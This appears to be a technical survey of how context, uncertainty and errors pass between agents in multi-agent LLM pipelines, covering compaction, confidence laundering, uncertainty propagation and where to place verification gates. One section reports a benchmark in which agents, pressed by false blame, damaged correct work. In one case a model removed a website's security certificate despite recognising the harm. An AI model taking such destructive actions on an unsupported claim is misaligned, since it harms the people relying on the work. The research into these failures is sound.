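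Wang and colleagues also found that summaries of shorter logs kept more. In one set of agent logs, the best methods kept about 90% of the instructions from 10,000 tokens and far fewer from 100,000, while the summaries stayed about the same length. Compacting early therefore seems to keep more each time, but an agent that compacts at 10,000 tokens has to do so much more often, and each new summary is written from the last. The study measured single compactions, so its results don't show whether compacting early keeps more over a whole session.

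Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied repeated compaction in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, using 147 tasks in simulated phone and web apps. The agent could always look up app data again, so facts left out of a summary were never permanently lost. It still did worse with summaries, or with its oldest steps deleted, than with its full history. Summaries were no better than deletion until space became very tight, when the agent solved 72.8% of tasks with summaries and 42.2% with deletion. Performance fell most on tasks that needed many steps. This is consistent with losses accumulating, but long tasks may also just need more of their history.

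To isolate the effect of the latest compaction, Min and colleagues restored the app to the same state at 590 compaction points and let the agent continue from each one twice, once with the previous summary and the recent steps in full, and once with the new summary and only the last step in full. With the new summary, the agent's first action was more likely to fail, by about one extra blocked action in every nine attempts. The agent then began repeating calls it had already made. It also became inconsistent on some tasks it had solved every time, which a single test run would miss.

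A practical alternative is never to compress anything twice. In *CliffCompaction* (Nguyen, Cho and colleagues, 2026), ordinary code removes long tool outputs from the newest stretch of the log, keeps short ones word for word, and discards the previous shortened block. With a limit of 16,000 tokens, Kimi K2.6 solved 61.4% of a set of command-line tasks this way and 55.5% with model-written summaries. The gains on other benchmarks were small, at 1 to 2 percentage points on the bug reports that Ganz and colleagues used. Because the method also stops a model from rewriting the text, the improvement can't be credited to single compression alone. The method would lose the midnight crashes as surely as any summary once they were two compactions old, but it suits coding because the agent can open the files again.

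### What it costs to keep the record

The hidden-worlds study recommends storing the full record outside the agent's context and giving it to whoever writes the next summary. This keeps the next agent's input short, but the writer has more to read at each handoff. If every life adds a record of the same length, writing eight notes in Relay means reading eight records and some short notes, while writing each note from the full record means reading 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 records. For *n* handoffs the total is n(n + 1)/2, which grows roughly with the square of the number of handoffs. Caching makes this cheaper, since providers charge less for text the model has just processed. For the models that Nguyen and colleagues used, uncached input costs five to six times as much as cached input. Eventually, though, the record no longer fits in the writer's context window.

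Passing the full record to the next agent has a different drawback, because the agent has to reread it at every step. In KC and Budathoki's study, the first prompt had a median of 87,000 characters with the full log and about 10,000 with a note. Even so, Qwen read about half as many tokens over the whole task with the log (811,000) as with the files alone (1.63 million), because it explored less. A free-form summary reduced the total further, to 602,000, not counting the tokens used to write the summary.

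Ganz and colleagues found that passing on the full log was much worse value when Opus took over from Haiku. Each of Opus's steps cost 2.2 times as much with the full log as with a summary, and the average task cost $1.61. Discarding Haiku's work and restarting with Opus would have cost $0.90 per task, including the cost of Haiku's work, and would have solved more tasks.

Cutting the record to save tokens may make an agent take extra steps, which a test that scores only the final answer won't detect. Liu (2026), in *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?*, cut an agent's history to a fifth of its length by dropping old turns. GPT-5.5 completed about as many planning tasks as before (85% compared with 80%), but its lookup calls rose from 21 to 64. They did not rise in a second environment, where the agent could see the relevant state directly. The extra calls are therefore a sign of what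 a particular summary is missing, and a handoff test should count them.

Training can also teach a model to write summaries that its successor can use. *CompactionRL* (2026) rewarded summaries for success later in the task. The summaries grew longer and more detailed, and the agent repeated less of its earlier exploration. Another option, which takes less compute, is to check each summary against the stored record without rereading all of it. The method in *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) looks up the tool outputs relevant to each entry and deletes entries that neither those outputs nor the previous summary supports. This can stop an agent's guess from being passed on as fact. It can't add an observation that nobody wrote down, and an error already in the previous summary could pass the check.

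If a summary has to leave something out, it should usually leave out the conclusion. *Reclaim Evaluation* (2026) found that when a memory kept a wrong conclusion without the work behind it, models confidently repeated the wrong answer, whereas with an empty memory they declined to answer. When the memory used the same amount of space to keep the source material instead of the conclusion, models could recover after a correction. But this worked only where the source was short and easy to identify. In the web-service example, the agent would have had to know that the crash times were worth keeping.

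## Does the next agent learn how uncertain a result was?

A result can look certain even when the agent that produced it nearly chose a different one. The next agent may then treat the result as settled because the first agent never expressed its doubt, the handoff left it out, or the next agent ignored it.

*Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) traces uncertainty through a compliance assistant. An employee asks whether to approve a laptop-purchase exception for a contractor. The policy passages the assistant retrieves cover employees but hardly mention contractors. Software can measure this gap in coverage and use it to trigger another search or attach a warning to the answer.

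Any of the three failures would leave the employee with the same unqualified answer. If nothing measures the coverage, there is no warning to pass on. If the software records poor coverage but sends only the draft answer to the next step, the warning is lost in the handoff. If the drafting agent receives the warning and writes "yes" anyway, sending it more information won't help. The first failure requires a better way of detecting doubt, the second a place for it in the handoff, and the third different instructions for the receiving agent, so a test has to show which failure occurred.

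### How a near-tie becomes a clean query

*Confidence laundering* happens when an agent has to commit to one output and that output doesn't show how doubtful the decision was. Suppose a research agent is choosing between two search queries, A and B. In one run it favours A by 51% to 49%, and in another by 99% to 1%. The search tool accepts only one query, so the agent sends A both times. The next agent sees the same text in both runs and can't tell the near-tie from the confident choice.

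*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* puts this formally. Let π₁ and π₂ be the two sets of probabilities, and let Φ be the rule that turns them into a single output. Then

Φ(π₁) = Φ(π₂) = A, although π₁ ≠ π₂

If the receiver estimates its own uncertainty from the query alone, using some function g, it gets g(A) in both cases. A better estimator can't fix this, because the difference between the cases is no longer in its input.

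The paper uses entropy as a rough measure of the loss. Entropy is 0 when one option is certain and 1 bit when two options are equally likely. The 51–49 split has an entropy of almost exactly 1 bit and the 99–1 split about 0.08 bits. After the handoff, the entropy is 0 in both cases, because only one query is left.

The clean form also encourages trust, because a complete tool call looks ready to run and a filled-in field looks as if someone has checked it. In one of the paper's constructed examples, a user asks where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The search results name two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard, but the handoff could still read "Hans Zimmer composed the soundtrack. Hans Zimmer was born in Germany," with no sign that the question might be ambiguous.

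The formal argument applies to a receiver that has only the query. A receiver that also has the original question and the same model could find the near-tie by generating several queries itself, though this would take extra computation. A 99% preference doesn't mean a 99% chance of being right, since a model can make the same mistake every time. Passing on the split would therefore reveal near-ties but not the errors the first agent makes consistently.

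### Four ways to pass on doubt

An agent can pass on its doubt through hedged wording, a confidence score, structured fields that name the source of the doubt, or some of the model's internal state. The paper calls these *carriers* of uncertainty.

Its experiment compared three of them with no carrier at all. Qwen-1.5B, a small model, used a web-search tool to answer questions from HotpotQA, a dataset in which most questions need facts from more than one source. The researchers ran each question 20 times and grouped the answers by meaning. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the spread is the *semantic entropy*:

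H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Twenty answers with the same meaning give an entropy of 0. The researchers labelled questions with high entropy as uncertain, then tested how well a classifier could predict the label from what the agent handed over.

| What came with the answer | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| A confidence-like score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| A description of the uncertainty in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |
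| Internal state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

AUROC is the chance that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen uncertain question above a randomly chosen certain one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. By this measure, the classifier identified uncertain questions better from words than from a number, and best from internal states.

The accuracy column is harder to interpret. In a separate analysis of 600 questions, 79% counted as highly uncertain. If the carrier test had the same mix, a classifier that called every question uncertain would be right 79% of the time, as often as the one that read the description in words. In the same analysis, the highly uncertain share was similar for questions that the dataset rates easy (78%), medium (82%) and hard (77%), so a receiver can't use a question's difficulty as a substitute for a carrier.

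This is thin evidence for a general claim because it comes from a position paper and one small model that had high uncertainty on most questions. The labels record how much the answers varied, not whether they were wrong. The receiver was a classifier, so the experiment can't show whether an agent would change its behavior if given the same information. The paper also reports that an uncertainty signal reduced overconfidence in every model in a second comparison, but it doesn't explain how that comparison worked.

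The test didn't include structured fields, but there is a good argument for them. A score of 60% could mean that the request was ambiguous, that a number was hard to read or that two sources disagreed. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) matches different kinds of doubt to different responses. An agent should ask the user about an ambiguous request, search or hand the decision to someone else when it lacks knowledge, and query again or use another source when a tool is unreliable. If an early error may have affected later steps, the agent should go back and replan. If several agents agree because they share a blind spot, the system should keep any dissenting view instead of counting votes.

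For the poorly scanned drug-trial report, a useful entry would be "relapses in treated group: 6; could be 8; digit unclear in scan; check the original". Xia and colleagues would also record whose uncertainty it is and what the entry is for, because agents can interpret the same number differently after a handoff. For example, a later agent might mistake a score for the retrieved passages for a score for the answer.

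Internal states are the least practical way to pass on uncertainty in most pipelines. The sender has to expose them, which many commercial models don't, and the receiver has to be compatible. People can't read them, so the paper recommends pairing them with a readable summary. It also says scores and written notes are good enough when the risk is simple or easy to describe.

### What "likely" is worth

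Hedged wording is the easiest way to pass on uncertainty, because any model can write and read it. How much it conveys depends on whether a phrase such as "fairly certain" has a stable meaning.

In *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) defined the meaning of a confidence phrase as how often a model was right when using it. They calculated this accuracy for each phrase on one set of questions, then used it to predict accuracy on other questions. They tested seven models, the strongest of which was GPT-4o. The average calibration error (the gap between predicted and actual accuracy) was 8.2 percentage points on new questions from the same dataset and 17.7 points on other datasets. The error on other datasets was slightly worse than the 16.6 points they got by asking the models to state their confidence as a percentage.

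The ranking of phrases by accuracy also changed between datasets. If "likely" marked more accurate answers than "possibly" on one dataset, it often didn't on another, and the average rank correlation between datasets was only 0.21 (1 would mean the same order everywhere). The accuracy of answers marked with a given phrase mostly rose and fell with the model's overall accuracy on the dataset, so "fairly certain" answers tended to be less accurate on hard questions than on easy ones.

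Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 mostly newer models on 11 datasets. They compared each uncertainty phrase with the model's consistency instead of its accuracy. They had the model answer the same question several more times and measured its confidence in a sentence as the share of those answers that didn't contradict it. For GPT-5, a phrase's average confidence on one dataset was off by 0.11 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for new sentences from the same dataset and by 0.26 for sentences from other datasets. Gemini 3.1 Pro was steadier, at 0.08 and 0.12, but that may be partly because all its phrases went with similar levels of confidence, in which case the choice of phrase conveys little.

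For most models, whether a sentence has a hedge is more informative than which hedge it has. The newer models seemed much better at keeping phrases in order when the analysis counted the absence of a hedge as a phrase, with rank correlations of 0.68 or more for most of them. Without that category, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though it hardly changed for Qwen3-1.7B.

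Both studies suggest that a tester can measure how often one agent is right when it says "likely" on one kind of task, but shouldn't assume that the figure applies to another agent or task. In a pipeline, the sender and the receiver usually have different tasks. It's safer to treat a hedge as a yes-or-no flag for uncertainty unless the team has measured that agent's phrases on its own work. Liu and Cohan's prompts also told the models to use a marker when uncertain, so agents without that instruction may hedge less. As Belem and colleagues found, a hedge may also be lost when the next agent paraphrases the message.

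### Why accurate scores don't add up to an accurate total

Multiplying the agents' confidence scores doesn't give the chance that the whole chain succeeds, for the same reason that multiplying their solo pass rates doesn't. This is true even if every agent's scores are perfectly calibrated, so that 70% of the outputs it scores at 70% are correct.

In Lin and colleagues' example, two agents depend on the same coin flip. Each succeeds only if the coin lands on the side it needs, and each correctly reports a 50% chance of success. Multiplying the two reports gives 25%, but the chain succeeds 50% of the time if the agents need the same side and never if they need opposite sides.

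For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the exact result depends on the correlation ρ between their successes:

P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

If each step succeeds 90% of the time and ρ is 0.5, the chain succeeds 85.5% of the time, compared with 81% if the steps were independent. With more than two steps, correlations between pairs of steps aren't enough to determine the chain's success rate. The formula also assumes that both steps must succeed and that the second can't repair the first.

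If the product of the agents' confidence scores is far above the pipeline's actual success rate, positive correlation between their errors can't explain the gap, because it would make the product too low. The tester should check whether the agents' reported scores are too high.

Lin and colleagues measured the correlation in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and found it was positive for both models they tested. After the first few steps, the product always underestimated how often the agent was still on track. In chains of separate questions, they found a small positive correlation in only one of four conditions, and it was barely distinguishable from zero.

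But in their broader experiments, with four models and runs of up to 50 steps, an agent's stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the step number. Combining results from all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the run. A test that averages over all handoffs could therefore miss the ones where the confidence scores are worst.

### Separating an agent's own doubt from inherited doubt

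An agent may be certain of its answer given what it received, even though what it received was close to a coin toss. Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2025), in *UProp*, split the total uncertainty at step t into these two parts. If x is the task and y₁ to yₜ are the decisions so far, then

H(yₜ | x) = H(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x) + Σᵢ I(yₜ; yᵢ | yᵢ₊₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x)

where i runs from 1 to t − 1. The first term is *intrinsic* uncertainty, which remains once all the earlier decisions are fixed. The sum is *extrinsic*, or inherited, uncertainty. Each term in it is the mutual information between the current decision and an earlier one, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

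Suppose that, of the two search queries, A always leads to the answer "yes" and B to "no". Once the agent has sent A, it is certain of "yes", so its intrinsic uncertainty is 0. But if the agent had a 51% chance of choosing A and a 49% chance of choosing B, the answer could almost as easily have been "no", and the inherited uncertainty is about 1 bit. With a 99–1 split, it is 0.08 bits. Measuring uncertainty only at the last step would give 0 in both cases.

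UProp estimates inherited uncertainty from a limited number of complete runs, because calculating it exactly would mean exploring every path the agent might have taken. At each step, it generates several possible decisions, follows one and measures how far the others are from it in meaning. When the alternatives are widely scattered, UProp estimates that the next step inherits more uncertainty.

Duan and colleagues tested UProp on operating-system tasks and on questions that needed several searches, with models such as GPT-4.1-Nano and DeepSeek-V3. Its scores separated good runs from bad ones better than existing single-step methods did, improving AUROC by 2.3% to 11%. The experiments followed one agent through many steps, so they didn't test handoffs between agents. UProp also needs repeated sampling, and it can count harmless variation as uncertainty, such as when the samples contain two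 different queries that would both find the right document.

### Following the risk through a graph of agents

Pipelines can branch and merge, so one agent may inherit errors from several others. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, treat each output as a node in a graph and draw an arrow from it to every output that used it. They then calculate the risk that output v is wrong:

rᵥ = 1 − (1 − uᵥ) ∏ₚ (1 − αₚᵥ rₚ)

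Here uᵥ is the risk that agent v makes a mistake of its own, rₚ is the risk that an input p is already wrong, and αₚᵥ is the chance that v accepts p if it is wrong. The product covers every input to v. Under this formula, an output is correct only if the agent makes no mistake of its own and accepts no wrong input.

In an invented example for the drug-trial pipeline, the extraction agent has a 20% chance of misreading a digit. The analysis agent has a 5% chance of making its own error and accepts 90% of wrong digits, so the chance that its result is wrong is 1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.2), or about 22%. The writing agent makes its own mistakes only 2% of the time but accepts whatever it receives, so the final sentence has a 24% chance of being wrong. A confidence score based only on the writing step would put that chance at 2%. If the analysis agent compared digits with the original and accepted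 only 20% of wrong ones, the final sentence's chance of being wrong would fall to about 11%.

The formula needs only one pass through the pipeline, so the risk can be updated as agents work. Its weak point is α, which relies on the model's own report of how far it accepted each input, because nobody knows during a run which inputs are wrong. The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but agents built on the same model tend to miss the same things. Finally, it assumes that rejecting a wrong input stops the error, but an agent that rejects a wrong digit may still not have the right one.

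Liu and colleagues tested teams of four agents on maths, medical and coding questions, using four open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The main results for the final output include 54 comparisons, covering three of the models and two ways of estimating each agent's own risk. Adding the propagation step raised AUROC in 52 of them. The paper's headline figures are average relative gains of 6.1% in AUROC and 47.6% in a second measure, which is higher when a method rejects wrong answers first. Many of the second measure's starting values were close to zero, so small changes look large in relative terms.

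The absolute AUROC values varied a lot. On medical questions in a fixed sequence, the AUROC for Qwen3-8B's self-rated confidence rose from 0.60 to 0.79. On maths questions with Qwen3-4B, it rose from 0.47 to 0.50, which is still no better than guessing, because propagating a score that contains almost no information can't make it useful.

### When a score isn't enough to change the answer

A risk score can prompt an agent to check a result, but Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LProp* that a score alone leaves out the alternatives the agent would need to revise its answer later.

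Suppose the extraction agent reads the number of relapses among 30 treated patients as 6, with 55% confidence. According to a later page of the report, more than a fifth of treated patients relapsed. That rules out 6, which is exactly a fifth. An agent that received only "6, 55% confident" can reject 6 but has no alternative to replace it with. If the handoff had been "6 (55%), 8 (40%), something else (5%)", the agent could switch to 8.

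LProp hands over a list of candidate answers. Each has a weight and a compressed piece of the model's internal state. When new evidence arrives, the method revises the weights:

new weightᵢ ∝ [(1 − g) × inheritedᵢ + g × evidenceᵢ] × exp(cᵢ)

Inheritedᵢ is candidate i's previous weight, evidenceᵢ is its probability given the new evidence, and g sets how much the new evidence counts. cᵢ is a learned correction for candidate i, based partly on the internal state. The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1.

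In the experiments, a source agent saw private evidence, and a receiver got the handoff and then public evidence in stages. LProp had the highest AUROC in all eight combinations of two models and four question sets. On yes-or-no questions with Qwen3-8B, for example, it scored 0.80 and the next best method scored 0.70. Its final answers were also the most accurate in every combination, though the margin was sometimes tiny (89.5% compared with 89.2% on maths questions with Qwen3-8B). It used 71% fewer tokens on average than UProp because it didn't need to sample extra runs.

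Shi and colleagues also tried handing over only probabilities, or a 128-token text summary. With Qwen3-8B, both recovered fewer errors than the full method and produced fewer correct answers on all four question sets. Internal states therefore seem to add useful information beyond the probabilities. But LProp has to be trained for each setting, needs access to the model's internals and doesn't transfer directly between models. It also comes from the same group as the confidence laundering paper, so it doesn't independently support that paper. A team using commercial models can still include the main alternatives in the handoff as ordinary text, so the receiver at least has other options to switch to.

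### When the agent has the evidence and acts against it

Preserving a result's uncertainty in a handoff is useless if the receiving agent doesn't act on it. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests how agents respond to an unsupported claim. In each of 365 tasks, the agent starts with correct work, either its own or inherited, then encounters a false claim in a message or file that this work caused a problem. The workspace contains evidence that supports the work, but the agent can't access the facts that would settle the matter. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

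Across 14 models running in Claude Code, agents damaged correct work in 12.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60.1% (MiniMax-M2.7) of runs. In one task, a manager blamed a website's security certificate for a fault. GPT-5.6-Sol removed the certificate even though it recognised that there was no replacement and that removing it would disable secure connections. Three other models with the same evidence kept the certificate and asked the provider to investigate.

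Stronger models were more likely to fail in this way. In 59% of the runs where Claude Sonnet 5 did damage, it had already cited the evidence supporting the work. The small model Qwen-3.5-9B mostly accepted the blame before making the change. A test that checks only whether the agent mentions the relevant evidence would pass many of Sonnet's damaging runs.

Delegation can turn an unsupported claim into a direct instruction. In one task, two files start in quarantine because a scanner flagged them as malware. A purported verdict from the vendor calls them false positives, a security lead presses for their release, and the prompt asks the parent agent to pass any release operation to a sub-agent. If the parent passes on only the operation, the sub-agent gets a clear instruction with no sign that the verdict is unconfirmed. Across tasks with sub-agent delegation, an average of 36% of follow-up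 checks on the work failed, compared with 12% in tasks where the claim resurfaced late in a long session. The tasks also differed in other ways, so delegation may not explain the whole gap.

Instructions that required new, checkable evidence before an agent reversed verified work reduced the share of damaging runs from 41.9% to 13.2% for two models across four agent programs. Software that blocked the destructive action did slightly better. But every accusation in the benchmark was false, so an agent that ignored all complaints would get a perfect score for avoiding damage. A fair test also needs cases where the doubt is justified.

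### How to test whether flags work

A test of flagging starts with a doubt that the tester has planted. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* suggests measures such as recovery recall (how often the system recovers when it should) and the false accept rate, but doesn't apply them. The drug-trial pipeline shows how a tester could put them into practice:

1. Make pairs of inputs that differ only in the doubt. One report has a blurred digit that could be a 6 or an 8, and its partner has a clear digit.
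2. In half of the blurred reports, make the more obvious reading correct. Otherwise an agent could do well by rejecting every doubtful value.
3. Run the whole pipeline on both versions and save every handoff.
4. Record whether the first agent flagged the digit, whether the flag reached the agent that had to act on it, and what that agent did.

A flag should count only if it identifies the doubtful item and gives the reason. "The treated-group count may be 8 because the scan is unclear" counts, while "these figures may contain errors" doesn't.

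The correct response depends on the kind of doubt, so the tester has to decide it before the test. If the original report is available, the agent should verify the digit. If the user's request is ambiguous, it should ask the user to clarify. If nothing available can settle the matter, it should not give a firm number. Withholding a number that the agent could have found with one lookup is also a failure, though a less dangerous one than guessing.

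Suppose the test has 100 blurred reports. The extraction agent flags 80, the flag reaches the writing agent in 60, and the writing agent responds correctly in 30. The overall recovery rate is 30%, which breaks down as

30/100 = 80/100 × 60/80 × 30/60

The pipeline expressed 80% of the doubts and delivered 75% of those, and the receiver acted correctly on 50% of the ones delivered. The receiver, which is the writing agent, had the lowest success rate, so better instructions for it would help more than better scan-reading. The tester can also test the receiver by writing a correct flag into the handoff by hand, which works even if the first agent rarely flags anything.

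The clean reports show how often the writing agent checks digits unnecessarily. If it also stops to verify 30 of 100 clear digits, the flags may have had no effect, because it checks about that often anyway.

Without clean cases, the easiest way to pass would be to flag everything. The following example has 1,000 reports, of which 100 are doubtful:

| How the agent flags | Doubtful reports flagged | Clean reports flagged | Flags that are justified |
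|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | None |
| Always | 100 of 100 | 900 of 900 | 10% |
| Selectively | 80 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 64% |

The agent that always flags catches every doubtful report, but its flags don't help the next agent tell doubtful reports from clean ones. The next agent either checks all 1,000 reports or ignores the warnings. A simple score is the share of doubtful reports flagged minus the share of clean reports flagged. It is 0 for an agent that flags everything or nothing, and 75 percentage points for the selective agent.

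A calibration score wouldn't show whether an agent's stated confidence separates good outputs from bad ones. Lin and colleagues point out that an agent can be perfectly calibrated by always reporting its average accuracy. If it is right 70% of the time and attaches "70% confident" to every output, its calibration error is 0, but its AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance at telling good outputs from bad ones.

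Not every missed flag or false alarm matters equally. Lin and colleagues compare the expected outcome if the system intervenes with the expected outcome if it continues:

advantage = E[utility | intervene] − E[utility | continue]

Suppose an action has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a check takes 2 units of effort and always catches the mistake. Opening the wrong file takes 1 unit to undo, so checking uses 1.9 more units than it saves on average. Emailing the wrong person does harm equivalent to 100 units, so checking saves a net 8 units on average. The same confidence score can therefore justify a check for one action but not for another, which also affects when a pipeline should pause.

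The share of flags that are justified also depends on the proportion of doubtful cases in the test. In the table, 64% of the selective agent's flags are justified. That figure would be 94% if half the reports were doubtful, as they are when every blurred report has a clean partner, and about 14% if only 1% were doubtful. A tester should therefore report the detection and false-alarm rates separately, then use them to estimate how many flags would be justified at the rate of doubtful cases expected in real use.

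## At which handoffs should checks run?

A pipeline could check every artifact before passing it on, but each check takes time or tokens and may interrupt good work. A team that can't check everything has to decide whether to check early, late, at the agents that others rely on most, or only when an agent seems unsure.

### How a wrong number becomes harder to find

In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) planted wrong numbers at the start of a four-agent pipeline and measured how easy the errors were to find after each step. A researcher agent extracts figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns the analysis into a short report, and a reviewer approves it. The reviewer never sees the filings, so it can check only whether the report is internally consistent.

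In their illustration, the researcher's output gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of the correct $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate a rise of 8.3% on the previous year, although costs actually fell by about 4% if the previous year's figure is right. The writer describes "significant cost headwinds" and blames supply chains, and the reviewer approves the report as well-reasoned. A reader with the filing could still catch the $71.2 billion error. If the writer had kept only the 8.3%, the reader would have to look up both years' figures and redo the calculation.

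The experiment used FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings with known answers. Singh and Pawar planted 346 errors across 140 questions, changing dollar amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points. GPT-4o then judged each agent's output without seeing the right answers. Separately, ordinary code compared the numbers with reference values. These are the percentages of planted errors they found:

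| Output of | GPT-4o judge | Number matching | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0 | 91.9 | 97.7 |
| Analyst | 60.4 | 73.1 | 84.4 |
| Writer | 53.2 | 65.0 | 76.3 |
| Reviewer | 50.9 | 67.1 | 76.3 |

Nearly all the decline came from the analyst and the writer, who transform the text. The reviewer mostly leaves it alone.

Some of the decline may be due to dropped errors rather than concealed ones. Every row counts all 346 errors, including any that an agent had dropped and the judge therefore couldn't flag. In a later run with a different model and no checks, 96.8% of the planted errors were in the researcher's output but only 65.9% were in the writer's.

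A better judge helps, but without the filing it can only assess whether a number is plausible. Of the four other models tested on the researcher's output, all now old, the best found 87.0% of the errors. All four found wrong percentages more often than wrong dollar amounts, which tended to look reasonable for a large company. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar gap in tests with faulty tools, where agents flagged explicit error messages in 91% of trials but plausible wrong values in only 59%.

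### Gates at every handoff

Singh and Pawar then compared three versions of the pipeline, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One had no checks, one had a check after the last agent, and one had a gate at each of the three handoffs. The gates were ordinary code that compared numbers with reference values. When a gate found a wrong number, it attached a correction for the next agent.

| | No check | Final check | Gates at every handoff |
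|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of planted errors | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gates added less than a second to each run, and only one of their 266 interventions rejected a correct value. But in 87 cases (32.7%), the wrong value disappeared and the next agent didn't supply the right one, which left a gap in the report. Singh and Pawar attribute most of the fall in quality score, from 4.44 to 3.93, to these gaps. The score measured only internal consistency, so a fluent report built on a false figure could score higher than an accurate one with a gap.

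The final check could not change the report, so the small differences between the first two columns, including the 0.28-point difference in quality, are probably chance variation between runs. The gates lowered quality by 0.23 points compared with the pipeline that had no checks, and by 0.51 points compared with the pipeline that had the final check.

### Early checks or the power to repair?

Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than whether there is one. Their experiment can't show this, because the gates could pass a correction to another agent but the final check couldn't. A fair test would let the final check send the report back for revision.

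Late checks can work well when the checker can test the work and send it back for repair. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of checking a coding agent's work, using seven models. The best results on average came from a separate critic that examined the finished work, ran its own tests and returned its findings for repair. Depending on the design, this raised average accuracy by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points on command-line tasks and by 3.9 to 6.6 points on bug reports, and added at most 25% to the cost. Reminders to check during the work gained no more than 5.4 points on either benchmark.

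Coding suits late checks because the files are still there at the end and the critic can run them. The financial reviewer received only rewritten text. Zhang and colleagues changed both who did the checking and when, so their results don't isolate the effect of timing either. They do show that a late check can be useful if the checker has its own evidence and someone can act on what it finds.

An agent may not fix an error even when a check catches it. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) tested ten agents on command-line tasks. When an agent's own check correctly exposed an error, the agent fixed it only 49% of the time on average.

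### Why three gates found little more than one

Singh and Pawar model the pipeline as a series of chances to catch an error. Their three gates flagged 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the planted errors, so the escape rates were 24.6%, 48.3% and 89.3%. Multiplying these gives the share that should escape all three:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6%

But the three gates together flagged 76.9% of the errors and missed 23.1%. The multiplication assumes that the gates fail independently, and they didn't. The first gate missed 85 errors, and the other two caught only five of those. Independent gates with the same rates would have caught about 48. All three used the same number matching, so if one gate missed an error because of how a figure was formatted, the others probably missed it too.

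The third gate's 89.3% escape rate also overstates how many errors it missed, because it is a share of all 346 errors, and only 24.6% of those were still in the writer's output when the gate examined it. If that gate flagged only errors that were present, it found about 43% of the remaining errors. By the same calculation, the second gate found about 74% and the first about 78%. Errors did get harder to find, but much less than the escape rates suggest. The 89.3% figure therefore doesn't support Singh and Pawar's conclusion that errors become nearly impossible to recover once they are part of a narrative.

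The paper recommends prioritizing the first gate over the others. The detection results support this, but many errors remained after being flagged. The first gate flagged 75.4% of the errors, yet 70.2% were still in the analyst's output. The share fell to 24.6% in the writer's output, compared with 65.9% in the pipeline with no checks. The second gate found few new errors, but it may have been important for removing ones that the analyst had kept. Singh and Pawar never ran the first gate on its own, so their results don't show how many errors would have survived with that gate alone.

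The design favours early gates in another way, because every planted error was there before the first gate. Real agents also introduce errors later. Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, include these in a simple formula for the share of outputs that are wrong after each step:

mₜ₊₁ = g + (1 − g)(1 − ρ)mₜ

Here mₜ is the share of inputs that are already wrong, g is the chance that an agent makes a new error, and ρ is the chance that a check catches an inherited one. If g is 10% and there are no checks, 41% of outputs are wrong after five steps. If a check at each step catches 60% of inherited errors, the share of wrong outputs levels off at about 16%. Even perfect checks leave 10% wrong, because they examine only what an agent receives and miss any new error it makes. A pipeline therefore also needs a check after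 its last agent, and some way to act on the result.

Early gates also need something to compare the artifact with. Singh and Pawar's gates had reference values for the figures. A real pipeline might have the filing, which is enough to check an extracted number, but it has no reference answer for a judgement such as whether supply chains caused a rise in costs.

### How far apart should checks be?

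More frequent checks cost more, but they leave less work to redo when one fails. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives a formula for the expected cost of checking every k steps and redoing the whole stretch after a failed check:

T(k) = (n/k)(k + c)(1 − ε)⁻ᵏ

Suppose a task has 12 steps, each with a 5% chance of error, and each step or check takes one unit of work. Checking after every step then takes about 25 units in total, checking after every fourth step takes 18, and checking only at the end takes 24. If the chance of error is 20%, checking every second step is best and takes 28 units. Checking only at the end would take 189, because the pipeline would usually have to start again.

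The formula assumes that errors are independent and that each check catches every error present. If errors become harder to detect as agents rewrite the text, the checks should be closer together than the formula indicates.

### How one false claim becomes a consensus

In a fixed sequence, an error passes each agent once. When agents read each other's messages over several rounds, they can keep repeating it until they all accept it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this like the spread of a disease. If sᵢ(t) is the chance that agent i has adopted a false claim by round t, then

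sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − βsⱼ(t))]

The product covers every agent j whose messages agent i reads. β is the chance that one such agent passes the claim on, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it. In a test group where everyone read everyone else's messages, the best fit for β was 0.37. At that value, an agent that receives the claim from one other agent has a 37% chance of adopting it, and one that receives it from three has a 75% chance (1 − 0.63³).

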